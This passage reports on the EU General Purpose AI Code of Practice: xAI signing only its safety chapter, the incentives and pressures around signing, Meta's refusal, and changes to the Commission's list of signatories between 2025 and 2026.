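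xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that this part promoted safety, while other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules were "clearly over-reach", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter whose evidence was most open to dispute was thus the only one that xAI accepted.

A signature is weak evidence that a company agrees with the code's view of the risks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused to sign but remained subject to Article 55.

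The first list of signatories to the code, from 1 August 2025, had about 26 names, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 in September 2026, with eight names removed and one added. The Commission did not explain the removals on the page, but none of the eight was a leading model developer. All the large companies that signed in 2025 were still listed, xAI was still bound only by the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still absent.
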